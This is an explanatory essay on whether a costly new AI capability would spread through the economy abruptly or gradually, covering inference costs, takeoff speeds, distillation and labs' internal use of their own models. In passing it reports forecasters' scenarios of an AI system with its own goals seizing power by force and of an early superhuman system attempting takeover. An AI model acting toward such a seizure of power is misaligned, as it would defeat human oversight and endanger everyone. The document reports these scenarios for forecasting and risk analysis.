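# Would an advanced AI capability that is expensive to run be deployed abruptly or gradually?

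## The question, and the costs on which it turns

Some AI abilities first appear only when a system uses a lot of computing power on each task, which is expensive. For example, a laboratory might build a system that can do the whole job of a good lawyer or engineer but costs $10,000 per hour of work. Some forecasters and policy researchers expect such a system to spread through the economy over years as its price falls, while others expect it to be widely used within months.

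Most employers would have no reason to use the $10,000-an-hour system when it first exists. Steve Newman compares the cost of AI with wages in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He notes that most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour. The system would cost fifty times as much as a lawyer who earns $200 an hour, and running it for a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million. Newman thinks a human-level system would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour and "profoundly transformative" at $1 an hour. He allows in a footnote that a superhuman system might be much more than a curiosity even at $1,000 an hour, but he leaves that case aside.

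Some things would change on the day itself, though. Rival laboratories and governments would learn that a machine can do the job, and anybody with a problem worth more than $10,000 an hour could consider renting it. Such a price is plausible. After OpenAI showed its o3 model in December 2024, the organisation behind a well-known puzzle test estimated that the strongest version cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and later raised the estimate to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

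### Paying once and paying every time

Any AI system has two compute costs. Training compute is the computing power a developer uses once, to build the model. Inference compute is the computing power used each time the model runs on a task. The developer can spread the cost of training across everyone who ever uses the model, but every new task adds its own inference cost.

If training costs F, the model handles N tasks, and each run costs c, then the average cost of a task is F/N + c. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, handles ten billion tasks and costs five cents a run, so that the average is 15 cents. These figures are invented, but the pattern they show doesn't depend on them. Now suppose that a new ability requires ten times the spending on either training or inference. If the developer spends it on training, the average rises to $1.05, but it drops back to 15 cents once the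 model has handled a hundred billion tasks. If the extra spending goes on inference, the average is 60 cents at ten billion tasks and still 51 cents at a hundred billion. More customers cannot push it below the 50 cents that each run now costs. By the first day of sale, the developer has already spent the training money and can profitably sell at any price above c. So an ability that came from a very expensive training run may be sold cheaply from the start, whereas one that depends on expensive runs cannot be sold for less than the cost of a run without losing money.

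Inference scaling means raising performance by using more inference compute on the same task. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists the main methods: sampling many answers to a question, letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and running larger ensembles of models together. The compute used is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) roughly estimates that multiplying inference compute by ten often improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by three to ten. His rule of thumb treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude), so a hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in training compute.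 He also warns that many of the methods eventually stop helping, however much compute one adds.

A laboratory can run a model at great expense, collect its best answers, and train a cheaper model to imitate them. This procedure, called distillation, replaces some of the cost of every future run with a one-time cost.

Since 2024, customers have gained the ability to choose how much effort a model puts into a task. Ord recalls a time when a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance. OpenAI's developer's guide now describes a "reasoning effort" setting, which on some models runs from none to max. Lower effort uses fewer tokens (the fragments of words in which these models read and write). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of effort for that model and prices of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks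 models, reports on its own *GPT-6 Astra* page that the model scores 43 on the company's index at low effort and 57 at max, and takes 3.1 minutes a task at low effort and 19.2 at max. A separate analysis by Artificial Analysis (2026) found that max effort cost $3.26 a task, with about 27,000 tokens of output. At the list price that output costs $1.35, and presumably most of the remainder pays for what the model reads.

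Customers can choose how much to spend on each question, so a high running cost need not apply to everything a model does. Ord imagines someone spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep problem in mathematics and the normal amount on everything else. But if a bigger training run produces a larger model, that model costs more to run on every question, including trivial ones.

Running a model at a higher effort setting does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of running that model on a set of interactive puzzles. With the standard software around the model, medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while max effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, probably because a model that reasons longer before each move wastes fewer moves. The useful measure is therefore running cost, which is the money it takes to have a model do a given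 task or an hour of work, including failed attempts. The price of a token or a single attempt can make a model seem cheaper or more expensive than it is.

### Three dates that people run together

"The year AI will be able to do a lawyer's job" could mean any of three dates. First demonstration is when a system first passes a capability threshold, such as doing that job as well as a paid professional, regardless of cost. Cost parity is when the running cost equals what a person earns for the same work. General availability is when any paying customer can use the capability.

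These dates can fall in a different order. A laboratory could demonstrate the $10,000 system in March and put it on open sale in April. General availability would then come years before cost parity, and few people would buy access. Or the laboratory could bring the cost down to $50 an hour and still keep the system to itself, because it thinks the system is dangerous or would rather use it than sell it. The date of cost parity also varies with the work. It comes earlier for work that pays $300 an hour than for work that pays $30, even if the same system does both.

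Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text under the human authors' direction.) The report separates the existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products, and both of these from measurable effects on society. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. The RAND scheme has no separate stage for cost parity, which is a real gap when a system is expensive to run, because between existence and deployment there may be years in which the capability works and is on sale but makes no commercial sense for most buyers.

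How fast AI systems approach a capability threshold is a poor guide to how fast they will be deployed. If no system could do a lawyer's job last month and one can this month, at $10,000 an hour, the capability has arrived abruptly, but law firms may still take years to adopt it. Models could also improve gradually at legal work over a decade, none of them quite good enough to trust, until a small improvement or a price cut leads half the firms in a city to switch within a quarter.

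The gap has been long for some past technologies and short for others. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although OpenAI had been selling access to earlier models of the same family since 2020. We can infer little from either case about a system that costs $10,000 an hour, because the factories were delayed largely by the work of rebuilding them around the new motors, and ChatGPT was free to use.

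### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Forecasters already have terms for part of this question. In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote a long report on AI takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, define two of them. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow over the same period.

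Davidson's main measure is of capabilities. It is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His model gives a median of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. Davidson says AI could automate a task only if enough computing power exists to run a copy for every worker it would replace, which is a much stronger condition than having one working copy in a laboratory. He does not require that anyone has deployed those copies, and he lists the omission of deployment delays among the model's limitations. He measures impact by economic output, for instance by the time it takes world growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%.

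The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains how AI's capabilities and its impact can take off at different speeds. Capabilities takeoff can be fast and impact takeoff slow if regulation and caution keep the systems out of the economy and those barriers fall only over decades. Impact can also grow faster than capabilities if businesses adopt each new generation of AI faster than the one before. In the report's extreme case, regulation prevents nearly all economic impact until an AI system with goals of its own takes power by force.

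First demonstration is an event in capabilities takeoff. General availability belongs to impact takeoff, since it depends on what a company decides to release and what a government lets it release. Cost parity is harder to classify because engineers bring it about, as they do other technical progress. But it fits better under impact takeoff, because a fall in price gives more people a reason to use a system without adding to what the best system can do.

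Davidson could mostly set this question aside because he expected running costs to be low. In 2023 he estimated that a suitable chip could be rented for about $1 an hour, and that ten of them would match a standard estimate of the human brain's computing power. The total of $10 an hour is a thousandth of the price in the hypothetical. His estimate depends on the brain comparison, and he cautions that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run, with the price falling afterwards. In that case, he writes, it makes more sense to track when automation becomes profitable than when it becomes possible.

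### Months or years

The gradual and abrupt pictures differ on how long a new AI capability that is expensive to run would take to go from first demonstration to wide use, when AI systems do a substantial share of the work it covers. In the gradual picture, this takes years, because high running costs hold deployment back and the fall in price sets the pace. In the abrupt picture, it takes months or less, despite the high initial cost. The boundary is around a year, so a deployment that took fourteen months would be little evidence against either picture.

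Neither picture includes a claim about how suddenly the threshold itself is crossed. Both therefore differ from "slow takeoff" as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined it: world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano's test concerns the whole economy, and the world could pass it even if many particular capabilities spread abruptly. Someone can also hold the gradual picture and believe that adoption will be very quick once a system is cheap. The disagreement is about the expensive period and how long it lasts before people use the system on a large scale anyway.

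Whether deployment is abrupt or gradual affects how much warning people get. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger, and less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Ord sees high running costs as an opportunity, because they might let researchers study human-level systems, and world leaders watch them work, before the systems transform anything. If a laboratory keeps its first demonstration private for six months, everyone else gets six months less warning.

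A slow deployment does not guarantee fair access. Davidson worries that fast AI progress has less time to spread around the world, which leaves fewer actors with the technology and makes it more likely that one of them gains a decisive advantage. But if a capability costs $10,000 an hour for years, only rich firms and governments can buy it during that time. Ord expects users with more money to get better answers, and in early 2025 he pointed out that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its product that used the most inference compute.

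The size of the first shock depends on how many copies are running when the effects begin, and the number required varies widely by type of danger. Newman thinks a sudden change in the whole economy would require many millions of copies, probably with robot bodies. A few expert-level copies in one laboratory might be enough for an AI-designed biological weapon, provided they understood how to make and spread the agent as well as design it. A group with $10 million could run three copies of the $10,000-an-hour system around the clock for about two weeks. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to be based on what systems can do, but think policy on jobs and education can wait for signs of economic change.

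## The case for gradual deployment

Much of the case for gradual deployment comes from Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University and author of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Ord published his argument in February 2025 and discussed it that May in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast. In October he revised it for the Centre for the Governance of AI as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

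The argument begins with a change in how laboratories improved their models. Until 2024 they relied mainly on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Then the press reported that larger pre-training runs were giving disappointing results, possibly because the laboratories were running short of good text. In the interview Ord pointed to GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. By his account, OpenAI released it with little fanfare, said that it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and about a month later announced plans to retire it. OpenAI had also published a chart showing that its o1 model scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it used more inference compute. Ord concluded that the next large gains might come from spending more each time a model is run.

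He acknowledged that others dispute this reading, and his own version of it has shifted. The February paper describes pre-trained models stuck at about the level of GPT-4, while the October report puts the limit at about GPT-5. The supposed ceiling rose by a generation in eight months, which is some reason to doubt it. But the rest of the argument requires only that some important capability first appears through heavy use of inference compute, before anyone can get it more cheaply, so the ceiling need not be permanent.

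### Fewer copies from the same chips

A laboratory needs a vast number of chips to train a frontier model, and it can use the same chips to run the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies at once. Ord considers this number important because it determines how much the new model can do on its first day.

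Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run one million copies of a model that owes its ability to pre-training. If a new, equally capable model instead relies on 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies, and the laboratory can use it on only 1% as many tasks.

We can also treat the hundredfold reduction as a loss of speed. Amodei expected the copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and dividing by 100 leaves them between a tenth of human speed and human speed. A million copies at a tenth of human speed do the work of 100,000 people, as do 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. Without the reduction, the laboratory would have the work of ten million people.

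The factor of 100 is probably too high, because the pre-trained model in the comparison would also be expensive to run. By Ord's rule of thumb, it would have needed about 25 times the training compute. Developers commonly split extra training compute about evenly between a larger model and more text, so the pre-trained model would be about five times as large and cost about five times as much to run. The difference in running costs between the two models would then be about twentyfold. This fits Ord's estimate to 80,000 Hours that each tenfold increase in pre-training that a laboratory replaces with inference makes every use about ten times as expensive. A twentyfold difference would still reduce the number of copies from a million to 50,000.

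The shortage also affects only the tasks that need the extra compute. If one task in a hundred needs 100 times the usual compute and the rest run as before, the average task needs about twice as much, and the chips can handle about half as many tasks. Most customers would notice little, and only those who wanted the new capability would go short.

A leak would not spread the capability quickly either. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Ord points out that a thief who stole the weights would save the cost of training but still have to pay for every run, and at the scale on which companies use leading models, running them would make up most of the total cost. People who download a model that its developer gives away are in the same position. In his October report, Ord adds an exception for somebody who needs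 only a few very good answers, for instance about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could afford to use a lot of computation on those questions, which would also give them more models to choose from, because weaker ones could then reach the necessary level.

### The price ladder

Based on earlier trends, Ord would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owner could have used the profits to rent more chips, run more copies and earn still more. Suppose a system costs $1 an hour to run and does work that sells for $50 an hour. Each hour of work then pays for 50 more. If the system instead costs $10,000 an hour, the same work loses $9,950 an hour per copy, so the owner has no profit to start this expansion with.

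The $10,000 figure comes from Ord's interview with 80,000 Hours. He estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more compute than the model before it. Suppose AI would transform the world once it reached the level of a GPT-6, two such steps beyond GPT-4. If laboratories had to reach that level entirely through inference, each use would need 10,000 times as much compute, and a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

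He is more cautious in writing. He says that each tenfold increase in inference may raise the running cost by up to ten times, and that human-level systems may for a time cost more than people. Whether they do depends on the starting price. A hundredfold increase would take a system from ten cents an hour to $10 an hour, which most law firms would still find cheap.

Ord does not expect a very high price to last. He imagines the cost halving every few months or so, from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, with new groups of users coming in at each price, because buyers will pay no more than an hour of the work is worth to them. A manufacturer that loses $40,000 an hour when its factory is idle would gladly pay $10,000 an hour for a system that can find the fault. At $1,000 the system might compete with the most expensive consultants, and at $200 with the lawyer from the earlier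 example. The date the laboratory finishes the model then matters much less than how fast the price falls afterwards.

If the price halved every four months, it would fall from $10,000 to $1,000 in a little over a year, to $200 in just under two years and to $50 in about two and a half. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested a slightly faster fall of about tenfold a year, which would bring the price to $10 in three years. He thought the true rate was probably a bit lower.

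Ord calls this a smooth transition, but the falling price alone doesn't guarantee one. Very few hours of human work are worth $5,000, while a great many are worth between $20 and $100. A price that halves every four months falls from $100 to $20 in about nine months. Use would therefore stay small for a couple of years, and then most of the potential market would open up in less than a year. Whether use then jumped would depend on how quickly organisations could change the way they work.

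### Demonstrations before large effects

Some people will have reasons to run a system even while it is too expensive for ordinary work. Ord's example, for an AI that costs $1 million an hour, was a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence before the United Nations General Assembly. For $6 million, delegates could try the system themselves and see what was coming. Wiblin added that the high cost might offer some protection, because if an early superhuman system tried to seize power, the world might not have enough chips to run as many copies as it would need.

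This kind of warning depends on someone choosing to give it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that many existing rules and voluntary commitments focus on deployed models. A company could therefore keep its most expensive settings for internal use without outsiders knowing what they can do. Figures for total computing power would not reveal this, because one task that uses a million times the normal amount adds the same amount to the total as a million ordinary tasks. Ord wants governments to require more openness about the best internal models.

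Expensive demonstrations are also less informative about the more distant future. Spending $10,000 an hour might show what $10 an hour will buy in three years, but only if the cheaper system works in much the same way. Wiblin warned that developers may change the design of their models in the meantime, and that people who had paid for an early look could become complacent.

### Who can pay

A high price creates inequalities, and Ord is most concerned about access that is never offered for sale. A company might use a million times the normal inference compute on its own work, or its home country's government might ask to do the same. Total use of AI would hardly change, but a few people would have advice that nobody else could match. Ord limits these worries to the next couple of years and makes no prediction about long-run access.

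Deployment to paying customers depends largely on whether the expensive tiers make money. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20 million. If a fifth of them also take a $200 tier, that tier brings in $40 million, and if a fifth of those take a $2,000 tier, it brings in $80 million. But if only one in twenty moves up each time, the $200 tier brings in $10 million and the $2,000 tier $5 million. Ord says either pattern is possible, and the difference could decide whether these models are profitable for their makers.

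The first pattern would weaken his case for gradual deployment. A laboratory with many rich customers could make money and buy more chips long before its system was cheaper than an ordinary employee. Reinvestment, which he expects high costs to prevent, would then begin early, though on a smaller scale than if the system could already replace most workers at a profit.

High running costs might spread power among the companies that sell AI. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so a few large firms tend to dominate the market. Ord compares inference-heavy AI to making hammers, where most of the cost is in making each one, and thinks smaller suppliers might find it easier to compete. If they did, competition would presumably help lower the price.

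### Where the argument could fail

Costs will eventually stop falling, and Ord says nobody knows at what level. The system might still be too expensive for almost every task. Wiblin replied that human brains use far less energy than these models, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. Ord agreed but thought such gains might require a breakthrough in how AI learns. If costs stopped falling at a high level, wide use would be delayed, but the eventual change could be more sudden. For example, if the price stayed at $1,000 an hour for five years and a new method then cut it to $5, thousands of uses would become worthwhile at once.

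A laboratory also cannot always find out what a model would achieve with a million times the spending. Models tend to lose track of their reasoning as it gets longer. Ord says that each tenfold increase in length takes a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), which he thinks has poor returns. The laboratory can instead run many attempts in parallel, but then it needs a way to pick the best one. Research has raised these limits. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But if a model cannot do a task at any level of spending, there is no expensive early version to demonstrate, and the capability may first appear in a later model that is already cheap to run.

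The argument also assumes that laboratories use the extra inference compute to serve customers. Ord recognises that if they use it to train better models instead, those models could be cheap to run and arrive more abruptly.

In an online question-and-answer session, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he has since predicted that heavy reliance on inference will limit itself by straining companies' ability to serve the models and customers' ability to pay. He therefore expected laboratories to return to getting what they could from pre-training, and to end up with a mixture of methods. The first version of a new capability would then cost less than in his original scenario, so the expensive period would be shorter. He also said that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost might keep rising partly because developers spend more on each run. In that case, first demonstrations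 could keep coming even as the systems behind them became harder to afford.

Another participant asked whether better models might be worth their higher cost. OpenAI had published charts showing its computing power and revenue both roughly tripling each year, and had argued that stronger models bring in the money for more compute. Ord thought it more likely that the growth in revenue had paid for the compute, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue. The question still matters for his argument because an assistant that can handle a month-long project may be worth much more than one that can do the same number of hours in disconnected pieces, and buyers might pay well above a normal hourly wage for it.

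### Costlier versions come first

An older argument for gradual change, from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, does not depend on inference scaling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, answered the essay passage by passage in a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. So by the time the better system arrives, its predecessors will already have changed the world a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with the history of British economic output, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve.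 Christiano accepts that there are exceptions and names nuclear weapons as the biggest.

An earlier system can be worse than a later one by being more expensive. If a laboratory can sell expert legal work for $50 an hour, a year or two earlier it could perhaps have produced the same work for several hundred dollars an hour by letting a weaker model reason for longer or try more times. Ord's account of inference scaling explains how these more expensive precursors would arise. The customers who valued the work most would already have been using them.

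Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist but denies that their effects must be proportional to how closely they resemble the final technology. He writes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but that those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. His main example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

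Christiano had anticipated the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution had not selected them for usefulness, so usefulness could leap when humans appeared. He expected engineers to improve it more steadily because they will work on it directly. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once. Developers might find such a change before their earlier, weaker systems had spread through the economy.

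Yudkowsky's reply is a stronger objection to the claim that a worse system comes first than to the claim that a costlier one does. The prototypes and chimpanzees in his examples could not do the job at all, whereas an AI lawyer that costs $10,000 an hour can, and a few clients will pay for it. His objection applies in full wherever extra spending cannot make up for a weaker model, because the expensive precursor would then be no more useful than an aeroplane that cannot take off.

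Yudkowsky also expects ordinary deployment to be slow, but for reasons unrelated to price. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy causes most of the remaining delay, so a faster designer would change little. He thinks world output will probably stay on its usual trend until an AI system powerful enough to get around such obstacles abruptly ends the world. He also doubts that early signs would lead to action. Christiano expected people to be alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky replied that during the Covid pandemic, governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories and American regulators remained slow. He thinks a demonstration at the United Nations might get a similar response.

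### The rollout that this picture predicts

If deployment is gradual, customers would use the $10,000 system on a small number of very valuable problems in its first year. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where the answer can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A chip designer might use the system to find an error before manufacturing begins. A law firm might buy a few hours for its largest case and use a cheaper model for everything else.

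The laboratory would sell the system in tiers, and at first only the most expensive tier would include the new capability. As the running cost fell, the laboratory would add the capability to cheaper tiers. Its price might take two or three years to fall to that of ordinary professional work, and firms would then need more time to reorganise their work to use it.

Total use of AI would not jump when the system went on sale, because the laboratory would have the same chips as the day before. If the new system needed 100 times as much compute as the old model, each hour of its work would use chips that could have run the old model for 100 hours, and customers would still be paying for those hours. Use of the new system could therefore grow only as the laboratory added chips, cut the running cost or found buyers willing to pay more than its existing customers.

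## The case for abrupt deployment

People who expect abrupt deployment can accept that the first version of a new capability will be expensive to run. They might think a laboratory would have enough chips to use it heavily anyway, or would make it cheap before selling it. They might also expect the laboratory to use it for its own research while outsiders saw little, or think that a few expensive runs could change a lot by themselves. Each argument could hold even if the other three failed. Ord offers support for several of them, although he also developed much of the case for gradual deployment.

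### From training to running

If training a model took C operations (single additions or multiplications) over T seconds, the training chips can perform about C/T operations a second. If one copy of the model needs r operations a second to work at human speed, those chips can run about C/(T × r) copies at once.

Davidson did this calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training used 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token took about 10¹² operations, so the training chips could produce about 3 million tokens a second. He counted ten tokens a second as the output of one person thinking and writing, so the chips could run about 300,000 copies at that speed.

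Under the older way of improving models, the number of copies that the training chips could run grows with each generation. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times the compute to train but only ten times as much to run. The chips that train it could therefore run ten times as many copies. Davidson extrapolated to 3 million copies for the next such model and 30 million for the one after that.

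Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He drew on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that a human-level system, arriving around 2036, would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that went into training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money to rent more hardware, and to look for ways to run more copies on the chips they already had.

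Amodei's estimate is lower, at millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says this estimate matches the size that computing clusters should reach by about 2027. He asks the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He acknowledges that the copies may often have to wait for slower software or the physical world.

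Dean (2025) gives a more detailed estimate in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the rapid automation of AI research. He expected the leading company to have computing power equal to 15–20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. With 6% of that, the company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, which would match the thinking of 50 million people. His detailed table has a lower figure of 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. Elsewhere he treats 230 tokens a second as roughly 20 times human speed, so those copies would match about 22 million people.

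The number of copies also depends on how fast each one has to work. Dean calculates that a thousand specialised chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster setup produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because the chips spend more of their capacity moving data. A laboratory that wanted quick answers to hard problems could therefore run far fewer copies than the largest estimates imply.

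If the new capability needs 100 times as much inference compute for the same work, every estimate loses two zeros.

| Estimate | Equivalent number of people | With running cost 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Cold Takes, for about 2036 | 300 million | 3 million |
| Amodei, for each million copies | 10 million to 100 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Dean, headline figure for late 2027 | 50 million | 500,000 |

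Half a million extra workers would make little difference in a world with about five billion people of working age, but they would matter a great deal to a single company that put them all on one project. The hundredfold increase is therefore a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change on the first day, but a weaker reason to dismiss worries about what the laboratory itself might do.

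The estimates also assume that the chips are available for this work. Dean expected that in late 2027 the leading company would use about 20% of its computing power on training runs, 35% on research experiments and only 13% on serving customers. Having the chips makes abrupt deployment possible, but the laboratory would still have to find customers with work for all the copies, and a high price could leave most of that capacity unsold.

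### Making the system cheap before selling it

Distillation might let a laboratory avoid selling the expensive system. Suppose it runs a $10,000-an-hour system for 100,000 hours, at a cost of $1 billion, and trains a smaller model on its outputs. If it sells 100 million hours of the smaller model's work, the $1 billion adds $10 to the cost of each hour. Customers might pay $50 an hour for something close to the original's ability without ever having had access to the $10,000 version.

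Repeating the process might improve a model much further. AI researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. In each round, the laboratory amplifies a model by giving it extra inference compute, then distils the improved performance into a new model. The next round starts from that new model.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it described in 2017. Ord explains that the program began as a neural network with random settings. Given a board position, the network estimated which move a skilled player would choose and how likely the current player was to win. It could pick a move immediately, by something like intuition.

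DeepMind amplified the network by combining it with a search that looked many moves ahead and ran the network thousands of times. Two copies of this stronger player, which was much more expensive to run, then played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind did the distillation step by training the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The improved network played better without any search and also guided the next round of searching better. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation, the program stopped improving.

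On the Elo rating scale, a player who leads by 400 points should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had 3,739. With search, the final AlphaGo Zero reached an estimated 5,185. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while using search. By day 40 it could play at a professional level without search, using a tiny fraction of the computation per move. A professional-level player that was cheap to run therefore followed the expensive one within six weeks. If a laboratory could do the same for legal work, the system might become cheap to run before the laboratory had finished testing the product.

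The same ratings show the limits of distillation. Without search, the network was 2,130 points weaker than the full system and also weaker than AlphaGo Lee. Whether distillation eliminates the expensive phase therefore depends on the level of capability in question. It made professional-level Go inexpensive to run, but play at a rating of 5,185 remained expensive because it still required search.

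Nobody knows whether a language model can improve in the same way. In Ord's example, a laboratory would start with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning. It would let the model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers straight away, and repeat. Ord thinks each round might take much less time than the gap between large pre-training runs. But progress might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. The method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Go is an even easier case, because the rules determine who has won.

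There is little public evidence from language models. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1, which would be one round of the process. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI used about a fifth of its computing power to produce training data, partly by generating many answers and keeping the good ones. But in October 2025 Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full repeated process successfully on a language model, which he took as a reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI contributes to the company's own work, has figures for code, experiments and completed tasks but none for repeated distillation. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep a successful training method secret, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that repeated distillation has failed.

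If the method did work, outsiders might not find out until the model went on sale. Ord notes that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of a powerful model only once a company places it on the EU market, so a company could go through many rounds before then. The public and policymakers would have had no chance to try the intermediate models, and Ord expects "a more abrupt shock to the world" when the best model is deployed.

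### The laboratory as first customer

A system that is too expensive for law firms may still be worth running inside the laboratory that built it. Dean forecast that a leading AI company would spend at least $30 billion on computing in 2026. If a research system made all this computing 1% more efficient, the company would save $300 million a year, enough to pay for 30,000 hours of a $10,000-an-hour system, or 15 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. An outside customer would get no such benefit from a slightly better AI model, and could only compare the system's price with the cost of a human employee.

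Dean expects this difference in value to change how companies use their chips. In his forecast, external customers' share of the leading company's computing power falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, though the amount they receive grows more than twentyfold. The share for internal work other than training runs rises from 25% to 63%. The company delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the figures for 2027 depend on the scenario's assumption that AI research is already largely automated by then.

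By late 2026, AI companies were already heavy users of their own systems. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its median researcher by use of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but these are still large amounts to spend on one employee. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly.

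The whole research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June 2026, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

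Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is far fewer than the million copies Dean forecast for the end of 2027, but already a large workforce for a single company.

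These numbers support the claim that a laboratory will be an early and heavy user of its own models. For deployment to be abrupt, that use must also produce a much better or cheaper model before outsiders have had time to adjust. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work, and that models might be as little as one or two years away from being able to build their successors by themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites a test in which models must reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, though reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one.

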